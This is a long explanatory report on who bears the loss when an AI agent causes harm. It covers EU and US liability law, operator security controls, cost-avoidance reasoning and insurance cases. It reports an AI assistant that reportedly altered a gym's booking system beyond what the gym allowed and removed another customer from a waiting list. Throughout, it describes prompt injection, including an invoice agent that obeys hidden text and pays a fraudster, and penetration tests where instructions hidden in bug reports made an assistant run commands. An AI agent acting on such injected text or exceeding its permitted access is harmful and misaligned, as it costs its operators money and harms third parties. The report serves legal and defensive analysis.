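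A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will ask what the public can expect, which may differ from what a particular customer knew. They must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn new behaviour after its sale. They must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so a security flaw can make a product defective.

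According to the directive, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. This passage is in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so it is strong guidance. However, a warning is still part of the product's presentation and could affect what the public expects.

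Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The directive's example is a person who loses concentration while operating a machine. A user who has answered 50 approval prompts and no longer reads them carefully is in a similar position, so a vendor could find it hard to argue that this user's approval made a dangerous agent safe.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor that warned customers about prompt injection could hardly argue that it was undiscoverable. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a vendor would not be liable just because a rival's agent resists injection more often.

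The manufacturer's liability to the victim also stays the same when a third party helped cause the damage. The directive gives the example of an attacker who exploits a vulnerability. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was careless, for instance by failing to install a security update. But the manufacturer can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the victim.

Victims will also get some help with proof. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect was likely. This could matter a good deal for agents, since the vendor often holds the best records of how they work.

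### Could the firm use these rules?

The 20-person firm could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons, not companies, can. The directive also doesn't cover "pure economic loss", which is lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, so a private individual whose agent sent his savings to a fraudster could not claim either.

The directive would cover the loss if an agent deleted family photographs from an employee's own laptop and recovering them cost money. It would not cover the loss of the firm's accounts from the same laptop, because it excludes data used professionally, even if that data is also used privately.

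Victims who lose money can still bring whatever claims national law gives them, such as for breach of contract or negligence, but the directive's ban on contractual exclusions doesn't cover those claims. *Agents IA* (2026), an article from the French AI news site ActuIA, reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client. The directive would not prevent that.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people and businesses to prove that a company's fault had led an AI system to harm them. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that usually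 support the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green member argued for them by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But the Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers, and the harder case for lawmakers is an agent that empties a bank account without damaging anything.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It protects business customers as well as consumers. Regulators enforce it, and it does not itself give customers a right to compensation.

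*The Cyber Resilience Act* (cyberresilienceact.eu) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is wider than the boundary test that OpenClaw and Nous Research use, because it doesn't depend on what the vendor promised to protect. An agent that obeys hidden text in an invoice is susceptible to attack in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not the text gets past a login check or a sandbox.

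Every agent built on a language model is susceptible to prompt injection to some degree. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment makes that requirement relevant. Read literally, this could keep every email-reading agent off the market, which lawmakers probably did not intend. A regulator could avoid that result by looking at specific weaknesses, such as a payment tool that accepts any bank account the model gives it. The Act also calls a vulnerability "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice. No court appears to have decided how these definitions apply to prompt injection.

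The Act takes effect in stages, according to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Rules for the bodies that will assess products began to apply on 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that an attacker is actively exploiting, including products that were already on the market. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

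A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this duty. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, would not have triggered it, because there was no evidence that criminals had used it. In variant C, however, a fraudster has exploited the agent. If the regulator applied the wider definition, a vendor that closed the report as "not a vulnerability" under its own policy could be breaking EU law. Other customers might then get a warning that they would not have received under the vendor's policy.

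The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks during design, ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates during a support period. The requirement for secure defaults could be especially important for agents. A vendor whose agent can, by default, read strangers' emails and run any command without a sandbox will have to explain why that default is secure, and documenting the default may not be enough.

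The Act applies to software that customers install and to any remote processing that the product needs to work and the manufacturer is responsible for. A service that exists only in the cloud generally falls under another EU security law. If a vendor sells a desktop agent that sends requests to another company's model, the Act covers the agent but may not cover the model service.

Open-source software is outside the main duties if nobody supplies it commercially. Commercial supply includes charging for the software, using it as a platform to sell other services, and accepting donations above its costs in order to make a profit. OpenClaw's description of itself as "a labor of love" would therefore not be enough to exempt it. Hermes's status depends on whether Nous Research makes money from it, since being a company does not by itself make the supply commercial.

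Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may count as "stewards", which have lighter duties, including a written security policy and some reporting of exploited vulnerabilities. The foundation that now hosts the Model Context Protocol could plausibly be a steward. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product's security, and the Product Liability Directive also makes it liable if a free component is defective. These rules suit the OX Security dispute fairly well, because they give application developers a legal reason to check the components they use.

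### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the statute most obviously aimed at AI, but it would help the firm little. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and access to education, but paying invoices is not listed.

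Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and describe them in the instructions. The term covers use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a provider might have to plan for staff who accept an agent's recommendations without reading them.

Article 15 of the Act, on cybersecurity, deals more directly with attacks. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which describes prompt injection well. Because these requirements apply only to high-risk systems, the Act would require protection for a system that screens CVs, like the one in David C's example, but not for an agent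 that can send $40,000 to a stranger.

Even for the CV screener, the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but EU governments gave final approval to a postponement that June. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act says relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, although a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models sets out extensive precautions. They also think the Act relies too heavily on clear divisions between developers, vendors and operators. A regulator may read the text more broadly than these scholars do. But the list of high-risk uses seems a poor guide to which agents can do serious harm, because it classifies agents mostly by their purpose rather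 than their permissions.

### US contracts and lost money

In the United States, the firm's contract would probably matter more than any rule about defective products. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on the sale of goods. It lets a seller disclaim implied promises, such as the promise that a product is fit for ordinary use, if the disclaimer is clear enough. The seller can also exclude liability for losses that follow from a defect, unless the exclusion is unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair). Courts often apply these rules to software, but whether they cover online services is less settled.

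Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. Suppose the firm pays $200 a month for its agent and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees. The firm could recover at most $2,400 of its $40,000, even if it proved that the vendor had broken the contract.

A disclaimer is less effective against a specific promise. If a vendor states that its agent will never pay a new account without approval, it generally can't cancel that promise with a disclaimer elsewhere in the contract. A firm should keep a copy of the vendor's documentation from the day it bought the agent, so that it can prove the vendor made the promise. The limit on damages may still apply.

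The firm might try to get around the contract by suing for negligence or under product liability law. But under the economic loss rule, courts often reject such claims when the claimant has lost only money. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which concerned ship turbines, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer was not liable in tort to a commercial customer when a defective product damaged only itself. The Court reasoned that businesses can allocate this kind of risk by contract. It was applying maritime law, but most states have similar rules.

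That reasoning assumes the customer could have bargained. A shipping company can negotiate a warranty for a turbine, but a 20-person firm usually has to accept the agent vendor's standard terms or buy another product. Even so, courts rarely abandon the economic loss rule just because the customer was small. The firm would have a better chance if the vendor had lied about the agent's security, since many states allow fraud claims even when the loss is purely financial.

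### A warning or a safer design?

US product liability law still matters for people who suffer injury or property damage, and it has the most developed rules on whether a vendor is liable despite a warning. Courts have not fully settled whether software counts as a product under this law. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, but other courts may disagree.

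A claimant can argue that the seller failed to warn of a danger or that the design itself was defective. A good warning is usually a defence to the first claim but may not be to the second. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe. If a safer design is reasonable, the seller should generally adopt it rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk. The *Restatement* is a summary and proposal by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so it becomes law only where courts accept it.

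In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), the Supreme Court of Texas upheld a tyre manufacturer's liability for a danger it had warned about. A mechanic was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he fitted it to a 16.5-inch wheel. The tyre carried a label warning against this, but the jury found that a safer design was available. Some older authorities, by contrast, let sellers assume that customers will read and obey a warning.

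One strong argument for applying the *Martinez* approach to agents is that users who have been warned may be able to do little except avoid using the agent for its main purpose. The mechanic could have obeyed the label, but a user who knows that incoming emails may contain hidden instructions cannot see those instructions, and may have bought the agent so that nobody had to read the emails. The vendor can add a check once and protect every customer.

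Vendors can reply that broad access makes an agent useful. An agent that can't read outside email or make payments would be safer but would be a different product. Courts weigh an alternative design's cost and its effect on usefulness, so they would be unlikely to call an agent defective simply because it can act on what it reads.

The reply is much weaker when a narrow restriction would leave most of the product's usefulness intact. If the firm pays 200 invoices a month and ten come from new suppliers, a payee check would interrupt the agent only for those ten. A vendor would need a good reason to leave that check out.

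A vendor may have a defence if it offered the check as an option and the customer declined it. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus had no reversing alarm because the bus company, which knew the alarm was available, had chosen not to buy it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the buyer understood the product and could weigh the risks in its own operations. A bank's security department might be able to do the same with a payment agent, but a small firm that accepted the default settings probably couldn't, particularly if the vendor never told it how often attacks succeed without the check.

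### Google and the argument that users can check

A regional court in Munich considered a related argument about AI summaries in LG München I (2026). On 28 May 2026, it ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishing companies. Google's search box suggested searching for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", and the AI overview for that search stated that there were signs of fraud. The overview had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses, and its main source did not mention the publishers.

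Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this did not release Google from liability for the statements in the overview. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can harm someone even if the article corrects it. The court also noted that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

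That last point could apply to agents. A vendor that sells an agent as a way to save work weakens its case if it later argues that the customer should have checked everything the agent did. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026), a security expert, draws the broader lesson from the ruling that companies should not be able to "hide behind the excuse of faulty AI". He would treat an agent as acting for whoever deploys it. In the poisoned invoice example, that principle would first make the firm responsible, because it deployed the agent, but it doesn't settle what the vendor owes the firm.

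The Munich ruling applies to security only by analogy. The publishers wanted to protect their reputations, and the court granted a temporary order without awarding damages. The rule it applied does not require fault, but a claim for compensation often would. The publishers had never agreed to Google's terms or relied on the overview, but a firm that buys an agent has a contract with the vendor and may have received a clear warning.

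Other German decisions are mixed. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as evidence that courts are converging on holding companies responsible for what their AI systems state. But on 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume seller's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. The judges thought users would understand the summaries as drawn from other websites, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm finds this view closer to how AI search works. The Berlin and Munich cases involved different areas of law, so the rulings don't flatly contradict each other. Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling, So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (June 2026).

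### The broken login and the poisoned invoice

In variant A, a general warning that no software is perfectly secure would give the vendor little protection, because customers are entitled to expect a login check to work. A court might give more weight to a specific warning not to expose the agent to the public internet, if the firm had ignored it.

In the EU, the vendor would have to report the exploited flaw and inform affected users if the Cyber Resilience Act covers its product. The firm could not recover its $40,000 under the Product Liability Directive, so it would need a claim under its contract or national law. In the United States, the firm could argue that the vendor broke a promise to provide a working login check. The contract's limit on damages could then determine how much the firm recovered.

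The warning matters more in variant C because it described the attack that succeeded. The firm would struggle to argue that the vendor had failed to warn it, but could still argue that the check should have been on from the start. The economic loss rule would probably keep a US court from treating this as a product liability claim, and the EU directive would not cover the loss either.

The same argument could have more success with an EU regulator from December 2027, when the duty to ship secure default settings starts to apply. The vendor's page of warnings might then count against it, because its published test results would show that it knew which setting was safer and made the other one the default.

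## What must the operator of an agent do?

In the $40,000 loss, the operator is the 20-person firm, which decides what the agent can access and which of the vendor's safety features to turn on. Cloud providers have spent years explaining which parts of security their customers are responsible for, and AI companies have adopted the same explanation.

### The shared-responsibility model

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, the machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to update its operating system, set up its firewall and secure the applications on it. A customer who rents only file storage has less to do, because AWS runs the operating system too, but still has to decide who may open the files.

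Microsoft applies the same idea to AI by distinguishing three layers. The platform is the model and the machines it runs on, the application is the product built around the model, and usage is how people work with the product. A company that runs its own model on Microsoft's machines has to secure almost everything except the infrastructure. A company that buys Copilot is mostly responsible for usage, which by Microsoft's definition includes training users, controlling access and managing data. Microsoft recommends starting with a finished product such as Copilot because it requires the least expertise. Microsoft profits from that advice, but it is sensible for a small firm.

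The Frontier Model Forum divides security work among developers, deployers and users. Developers should train models to resist injection. Deployers should isolate the agent, give it only the access its task requires, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs. The Forum emphasises "deterministic" controls for deployers, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever text the model produces. Users choose which tasks to give the agent.

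The Forum also discusses the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is especially dangerous if it can see private data, read content from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. One proposed safeguard is never to give an agent all three abilities. The firm's invoice agent has the first two and can also send money out, so to adopt this safeguard the firm would have to give up some of the convenience it bought the agent for.

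### Where the division breaks down

The cloud model works well because each side can carry out its own duties. AWS can lock its buildings, and a customer can update an operating system. Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to divide this way. On its general page about cloud responsibilities, Microsoft makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". But a customer cannot inspect or retrain a model that runs on someone else's servers, and may not know when the vendor has replaced it.

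Microsoft's statement is fair if it means that customers should limit the damage an injection can do, but not if it means that they should stop the model from obeying one. Microsoft seems to accept this in practice, since it fixed EchoLeak on its own servers without asking customers to do anything.

Some operators can't easily limit the damage either. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) complain in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that developers often leave security to "end users who cannot fully assess the risks". They want suppliers to offer ready-made sandboxes that work without specialist knowledge. A small firm could reasonably be responsible for switching on such a sandbox, but not for designing it.

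### Which controls would have helped?

The firm still holds several useful controls, and each works against different variants of the loss.

| Control | Would probably have stopped | Would have reduced the loss or its likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's control page off the public internet | A, if the outsider came in that way | |
| Let only the owner and the bookkeeper order or approve payments | B, unless the thief is one of them | D |
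| Cap payments at $5,000 a day | | A, B, C and D |
| Have a second person confirm every new payee by phone | B and C | A and D |
| Run the agent in a sandbox that cannot reach suppliers' systems | E | |
| Give the agent its own credentials, for invoices and payments only | | E |
| Log each instruction, tool call and approval | | A, B, C and D, if someone reviews the log promptly |

A cap of $5,000 per payment would achieve little, because a thief could order eight payments. In variant B, the software has to compare the payee's account with the firm's list of suppliers rather than with all the accounts on file, since the employee's own account is probably on file for his salary. In variant A, an outsider who controls the agent's settings might be able to switch off the payee check, so having the bank enforce it would be safer.

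Logs are mainly useful as evidence after a security failure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, advises operators to keep agents from writing to their own logs. It also says that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

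One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies recommend giving an agent powerful credentials only when a task requires them and withdrawing them afterwards.

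In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case in which an AI assistant reportedly altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. A sandbox would work in variant E, but it would have been less useful here because the assistant had to reach the booking system to do its job. The user could have insisted on approving each booking, but only the gym could have made its system block the changes.

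### How well do operators apply these controls?

Even companies with specialist staff make basic mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues describe two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) that they ran in 2025 on commercial agent products. The first product was an assistant that helped programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in it, and the assistant might follow them once the project's owner asked it to examine the report. The testers used this to run commands on the machine hosting the assistant. From there they could reach copies of code from other projects that used it.

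The second product let customers build agents and run their own code on the provider's machines. The testers found that this code had unrestricted internet access and that the provider had left sensitive files where the code could access them. Data also remained from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another customer's data.

The first product's team had treated a user who asked for a review as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The team also relied on a list of permitted commands, some of which could launch forbidden ones. Its monitoring system raised no alarm, because the commands came from one of the company's own trusted services.

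The tests covered only two products, and the companies that built and hosted the agents were responsible for most of these failures. A customer could not have fixed the isolation between projects, for example. The tests are therefore better evidence that customers depend on their suppliers than that customers are careless.

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code in February 2026 and found that an operator can easily write a permission rule that allows more than he intended. OpenClaw has rules for the whole installation, for each agent, for each session and for each tool, and some override others. An automated audit may miss the mistake, because the rule is valid and only the operator knows what he meant.

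Many operators also run OpenClaw in ways its maintainers advise against. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports that about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet in late March 2026. Attackers could have exploited more than 15,000 of them directly through known flaws.

Larger organisations have trouble with agents' credentials. In a survey reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts, 31% let agents act under an employee's identity, and only 36% gave agents their own identities (respondents could choose several answers). A third did not know how often they replaced their agents' credentials, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

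Those figures come from a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), the survey's sponsor, Aembit, helped write the questions. Aembit sells software for managing agents' access. The title also overstates the result a little. It counts everyone who could not distinguish the actions "very clearly", and 69% of the same respondents agreed they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

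Surveys of actual incidents are harder to interpret. On 16 April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported 65% in a different survey. The figure evidently depends on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as an incident.

*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) describes a study of 602 companies that had suffered data breaches. The 92% covers only companies whose breach involved AI. To show that better controls would have prevented these breaches, the study would also need data on how many companies without an AI incident lacked the same controls. If that figure were 90%, the 92% would be very weak evidence that missing controls led to the breaches.

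An operator that wants to follow the agencies' advice may find that the tool it needs doesn't support it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, which tend to work until somebody cancels them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that makes it easier to issue limited, short-lived credentials.

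### What the law expects

Operators, like vendors, generally have to take reasonable care not to harm others. If the supplier in variant E sued the firm for negligence, the supplier could cite the agencies' guidance that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The guidance is not law, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful business would do.

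Showing that most businesses are no more careful would help the firm, but it would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

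Data protection law is more specific. Invoices and emails usually contain personal data, such as names and addresses. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the firm to protect this data with security appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. Article 28 requires it to choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees about how they will handle the data. If an injected email made the agent leak the inbox, the firm would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

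Regulators have not relaxed these duties for agents. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned that organisations using highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable under the GDPR, according to Covington's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The UK's Information Commissioner had taken the same position under the UK GDPR in January, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*. Article 32 requires appropriate rather than perfect security, so being fully accountable does not make an organisation liable for every leak. The vendor may also have duties if it processes the data on the organisation's behalf.

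The AI Act calls most operators "deployers". Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties, and they would not cover an agent that only pays invoices. But a firm that repurposed its invoice agent to screen job applicants could count as the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, and would then have a provider's much heavier duties.

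### When an agent gives a customer false information

A company may also be held responsible for what its system tells customers. The leading example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He booked two flights, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

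Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

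The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider what precautions would have been enough. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them. An operator with evidence of careful testing and a clear contract might do better. Other courts also do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

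The decision is still a useful guide for the 20-person firm. Suppose text in a fraudster's email leads the agent to send a customer the wrong bank details, and the customer pays the fraudster. The firm could not defend itself simply by saying that the agent wrote the message, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care, for example by having ordinary code insert the bank details into every message. *Moffatt* concerned the airline's duty to its customer, so it doesn't prevent an operator from claiming against its own vendor.

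### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

When several parties could have prevented a loss, one way to decide who should bear it is to compare what prevention would have cost each of them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This usually means that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent.

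Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has 5,000 customers and can build a payee check for $50,000. That is $10 per customer, far less than each firm would pay to have its own check built. But the vendor does not know whether a supplier has really changed its bank, and the firm can find out with a phone call. Under the rule, the vendor should therefore build the check and the firm should make the phone calls.

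Asking who could have prevented the loss most cheaply is more helpful than asking who caused it, because several parties always did. The rule can look unfair, since that party may not be the most to blame. A fraudster could prevent the fraud at no cost by not committing it, but he has usually disappeared, so in practice the rule applies to the parties that remain.

A different approach places final responsibility on whoever chose to use the agent. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) proposes a "downstream principle", under which anyone who accepts a service is responsible for relying on it. Under this principle, the agent is responsible for acting on the model's output, its owner is responsible for the agent, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the whole chain.

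This principle is simple and reflects the firm's free choice to buy an agent. But a firm can be free to refuse a product without being able to judge it. Burgess allows that negligence elsewhere in the chain may shift the blame, so we still have to ask what each party should have done.

### The Hand formula

Learned Hand offered a way to answer that question in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it. Hand wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

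B < P × L

The court found that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

The firm can use the same reasoning to decide whether to confirm new payees by phone. Suppose the calls cost $500 a year in staff time, and the chance of losing $40,000 to a false payee is 3% a year. The expected loss is 3% of $40,000, or $1,200 a year. Hand's formula treats the precaution as removing the whole risk, but staff will sometimes forget to call or believe a convincing story. If the calls stop half of such losses, they save $600 a year on average, which is $100 more than they cost, so a careful firm should make them.

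The calls are justified by a narrow margin. They save more than their $500 cost only if the yearly chance of a loss is above 2.5%. At 2%, they would save $400, and the formula would not require them.

In variant C, the firm loses its own money, so nobody needs to sue it for carelessness. The calculation matters if the firm claims against the vendor, because the vendor could ask the court to reduce the firm's compensation, as the court in the barge case reduced the owner's. In variant E, a selfish firm might leave the supplier's loss out of its calculation, but Hand's formula includes it in full.

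### What if the firm does not know the probability?

The 3% in the example depends on how many poisoned invoices the firm receives and how often its agent obeys one. The firm can roughly estimate the number of poisoned invoices from its past experience of fraud, but not how often the agent obeys them, which depends on the model and the vendor's safeguards. If the vendor has published nothing, that rate could fall anywhere in a very wide range. The figures below assume two poisoned invoices a year, each with an independent chance of success.

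| Chance that the agent pays a poisoned invoice | Yearly chance of a loss | Yearly saving from the calls | Saving minus the $500 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 1% | $200 | −$300 |
| 1.5% | about 3% | $600 | $100 |
| 10% | 19% | $3,800 | $3,300 |

The firm can still make a reasonable decision. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average is 4%, so it should expect the calls to save $800 a year and should make them. A cautious firm should make them too, because making the calls when the chance is 1% wastes $300 a year, whereas skipping them when it is 7% costs an expected $900.

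But guessing costs the firm money. If the vendor published the true figure, the firm would make the calls only when they were worthwhile, gaining $900 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $450 a year. Without the figure, it makes the calls every year and gains $300 on average. The information is therefore worth $150 a year to this firm and, if the vendor's other 5,000 customers are in the same position, $750,000 a year to them in total. Testing the agent and publishing the results would probably cost the vendor much less.

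The vendor may not know the exact figure either. According to the Australian guidance, gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems lack standard tests. Still, a vendor that has tested its product on 1,000 poisoned invoices knows much more than a customer who has tested it on none.

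A court would judge the firm by the risk a reasonable business in its position would have recognised. If the vendor gave no figures and advertised the agent as safe for email, the firm could fairly say it had no reason to expect a 3% chance of a loss. That excuse weakens as prompt injection becomes better known, and it would not help a firm that ignored earlier attempts at fraud.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the cheapest-preventer rule in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They proposed placing the loss on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A vendor that keeps its test results private is the only party that can do much of that comparison, which is a good reason to expect it to switch the payee check on by default. If the vendor publishes the results and the firm switches the check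 off anyway, the loss should fall on the firm under the same rule.

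## Who bears the loss under insurance policies and payment rules?

Regardless of who should have prevented the $40,000 loss, the firm will probably try to recover it from its insurer and bank before suing anyone. Insurers and banks already distinguish between a hacked computer and a deceived person, and how much a victim recovers can depend entirely on which of the two happened. An agent that follows malicious instructions in an invoice doesn't fit either description well.

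### Two kinds of cover for stolen money

Businesses in the United States usually insure against theft with a crime policy. Many crime policies have separate sections for theft by employees, computer fraud and social engineering, each with its own limit and conditions. Cyber insurance is separate and mainly covers the costs of an attack, such as forensic work, lost business and legal claims.

A firm can buy both cyber and crime insurance and still have no cover for a payment that a fraudster tricked it into making. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) explains that many cyber insurers exclude such payments and expect crime insurance to cover them. Crime insurers may exclude them too, unless the customer buys an amendment to the policy, called an endorsement. Some endorsements require staff to confirm any change of bank details with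 a separate call or email, and a firm that skips this step could lose its cover.

The endorsement often has a sub-limit, a lower cap within the policy's overall limit. Lion Specialty, an insurance newsletter, gives a range of $250,000 to $1 million for social engineering sub-limits. It also warns about the "voluntary parting" exclusion, which insurers use to refuse claims when an employee handed over the money willingly, even if deceived by a fraudster.

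Insurers have a defensible reason for this caution, since a phone call can prevent many of these frauds and generous cover might make customers less likely to call. But a business owner who sees "computer fraud" in a policy may well assume that it includes fraud by email, and US courts have disagreed about whether it does.

### Apache, Medidata and American Tooling

In the Fifth Circuit case *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), criminals posed as Petrofac, a supplier to the oil company Apache. One phoned an Apache employee and asked to change Petrofac's bank details. The employee wanted the request on headed paper, so the criminals emailed a letter from an address resembling Petrofac's. Apache checked by calling the number on that letter, and a second employee approved the change. Apache then paid about $7 million of genuine Petrofac invoices into the criminals'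 account. It recovered much of the money and put its remaining loss at about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears).

Apache's policy covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer. It considered the email "merely incidental" because Apache had authorised the payments after a flawed investigation, to settle real invoices. The judges also noted that almost every fraud now involves some electronic message, so Apache's reading would turn computer fraud cover into cover for fraud in general.

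Medidata, a cloud computing firm, lost $4.8 million after an accounts payable employee received an email that seemed to come from the company's president. According to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Finds Commercial Crime Coverage For $4.8M Email Spoofing Loss* (2018), the email asked for a transfer to China for an acquisition, and other officers approved the transfer. According to the trial court's opinion, *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017), the email was convincing because Gmail compared each sender's address with Medidata's staff profiles and displayed the full name and picture of anyone who matched.

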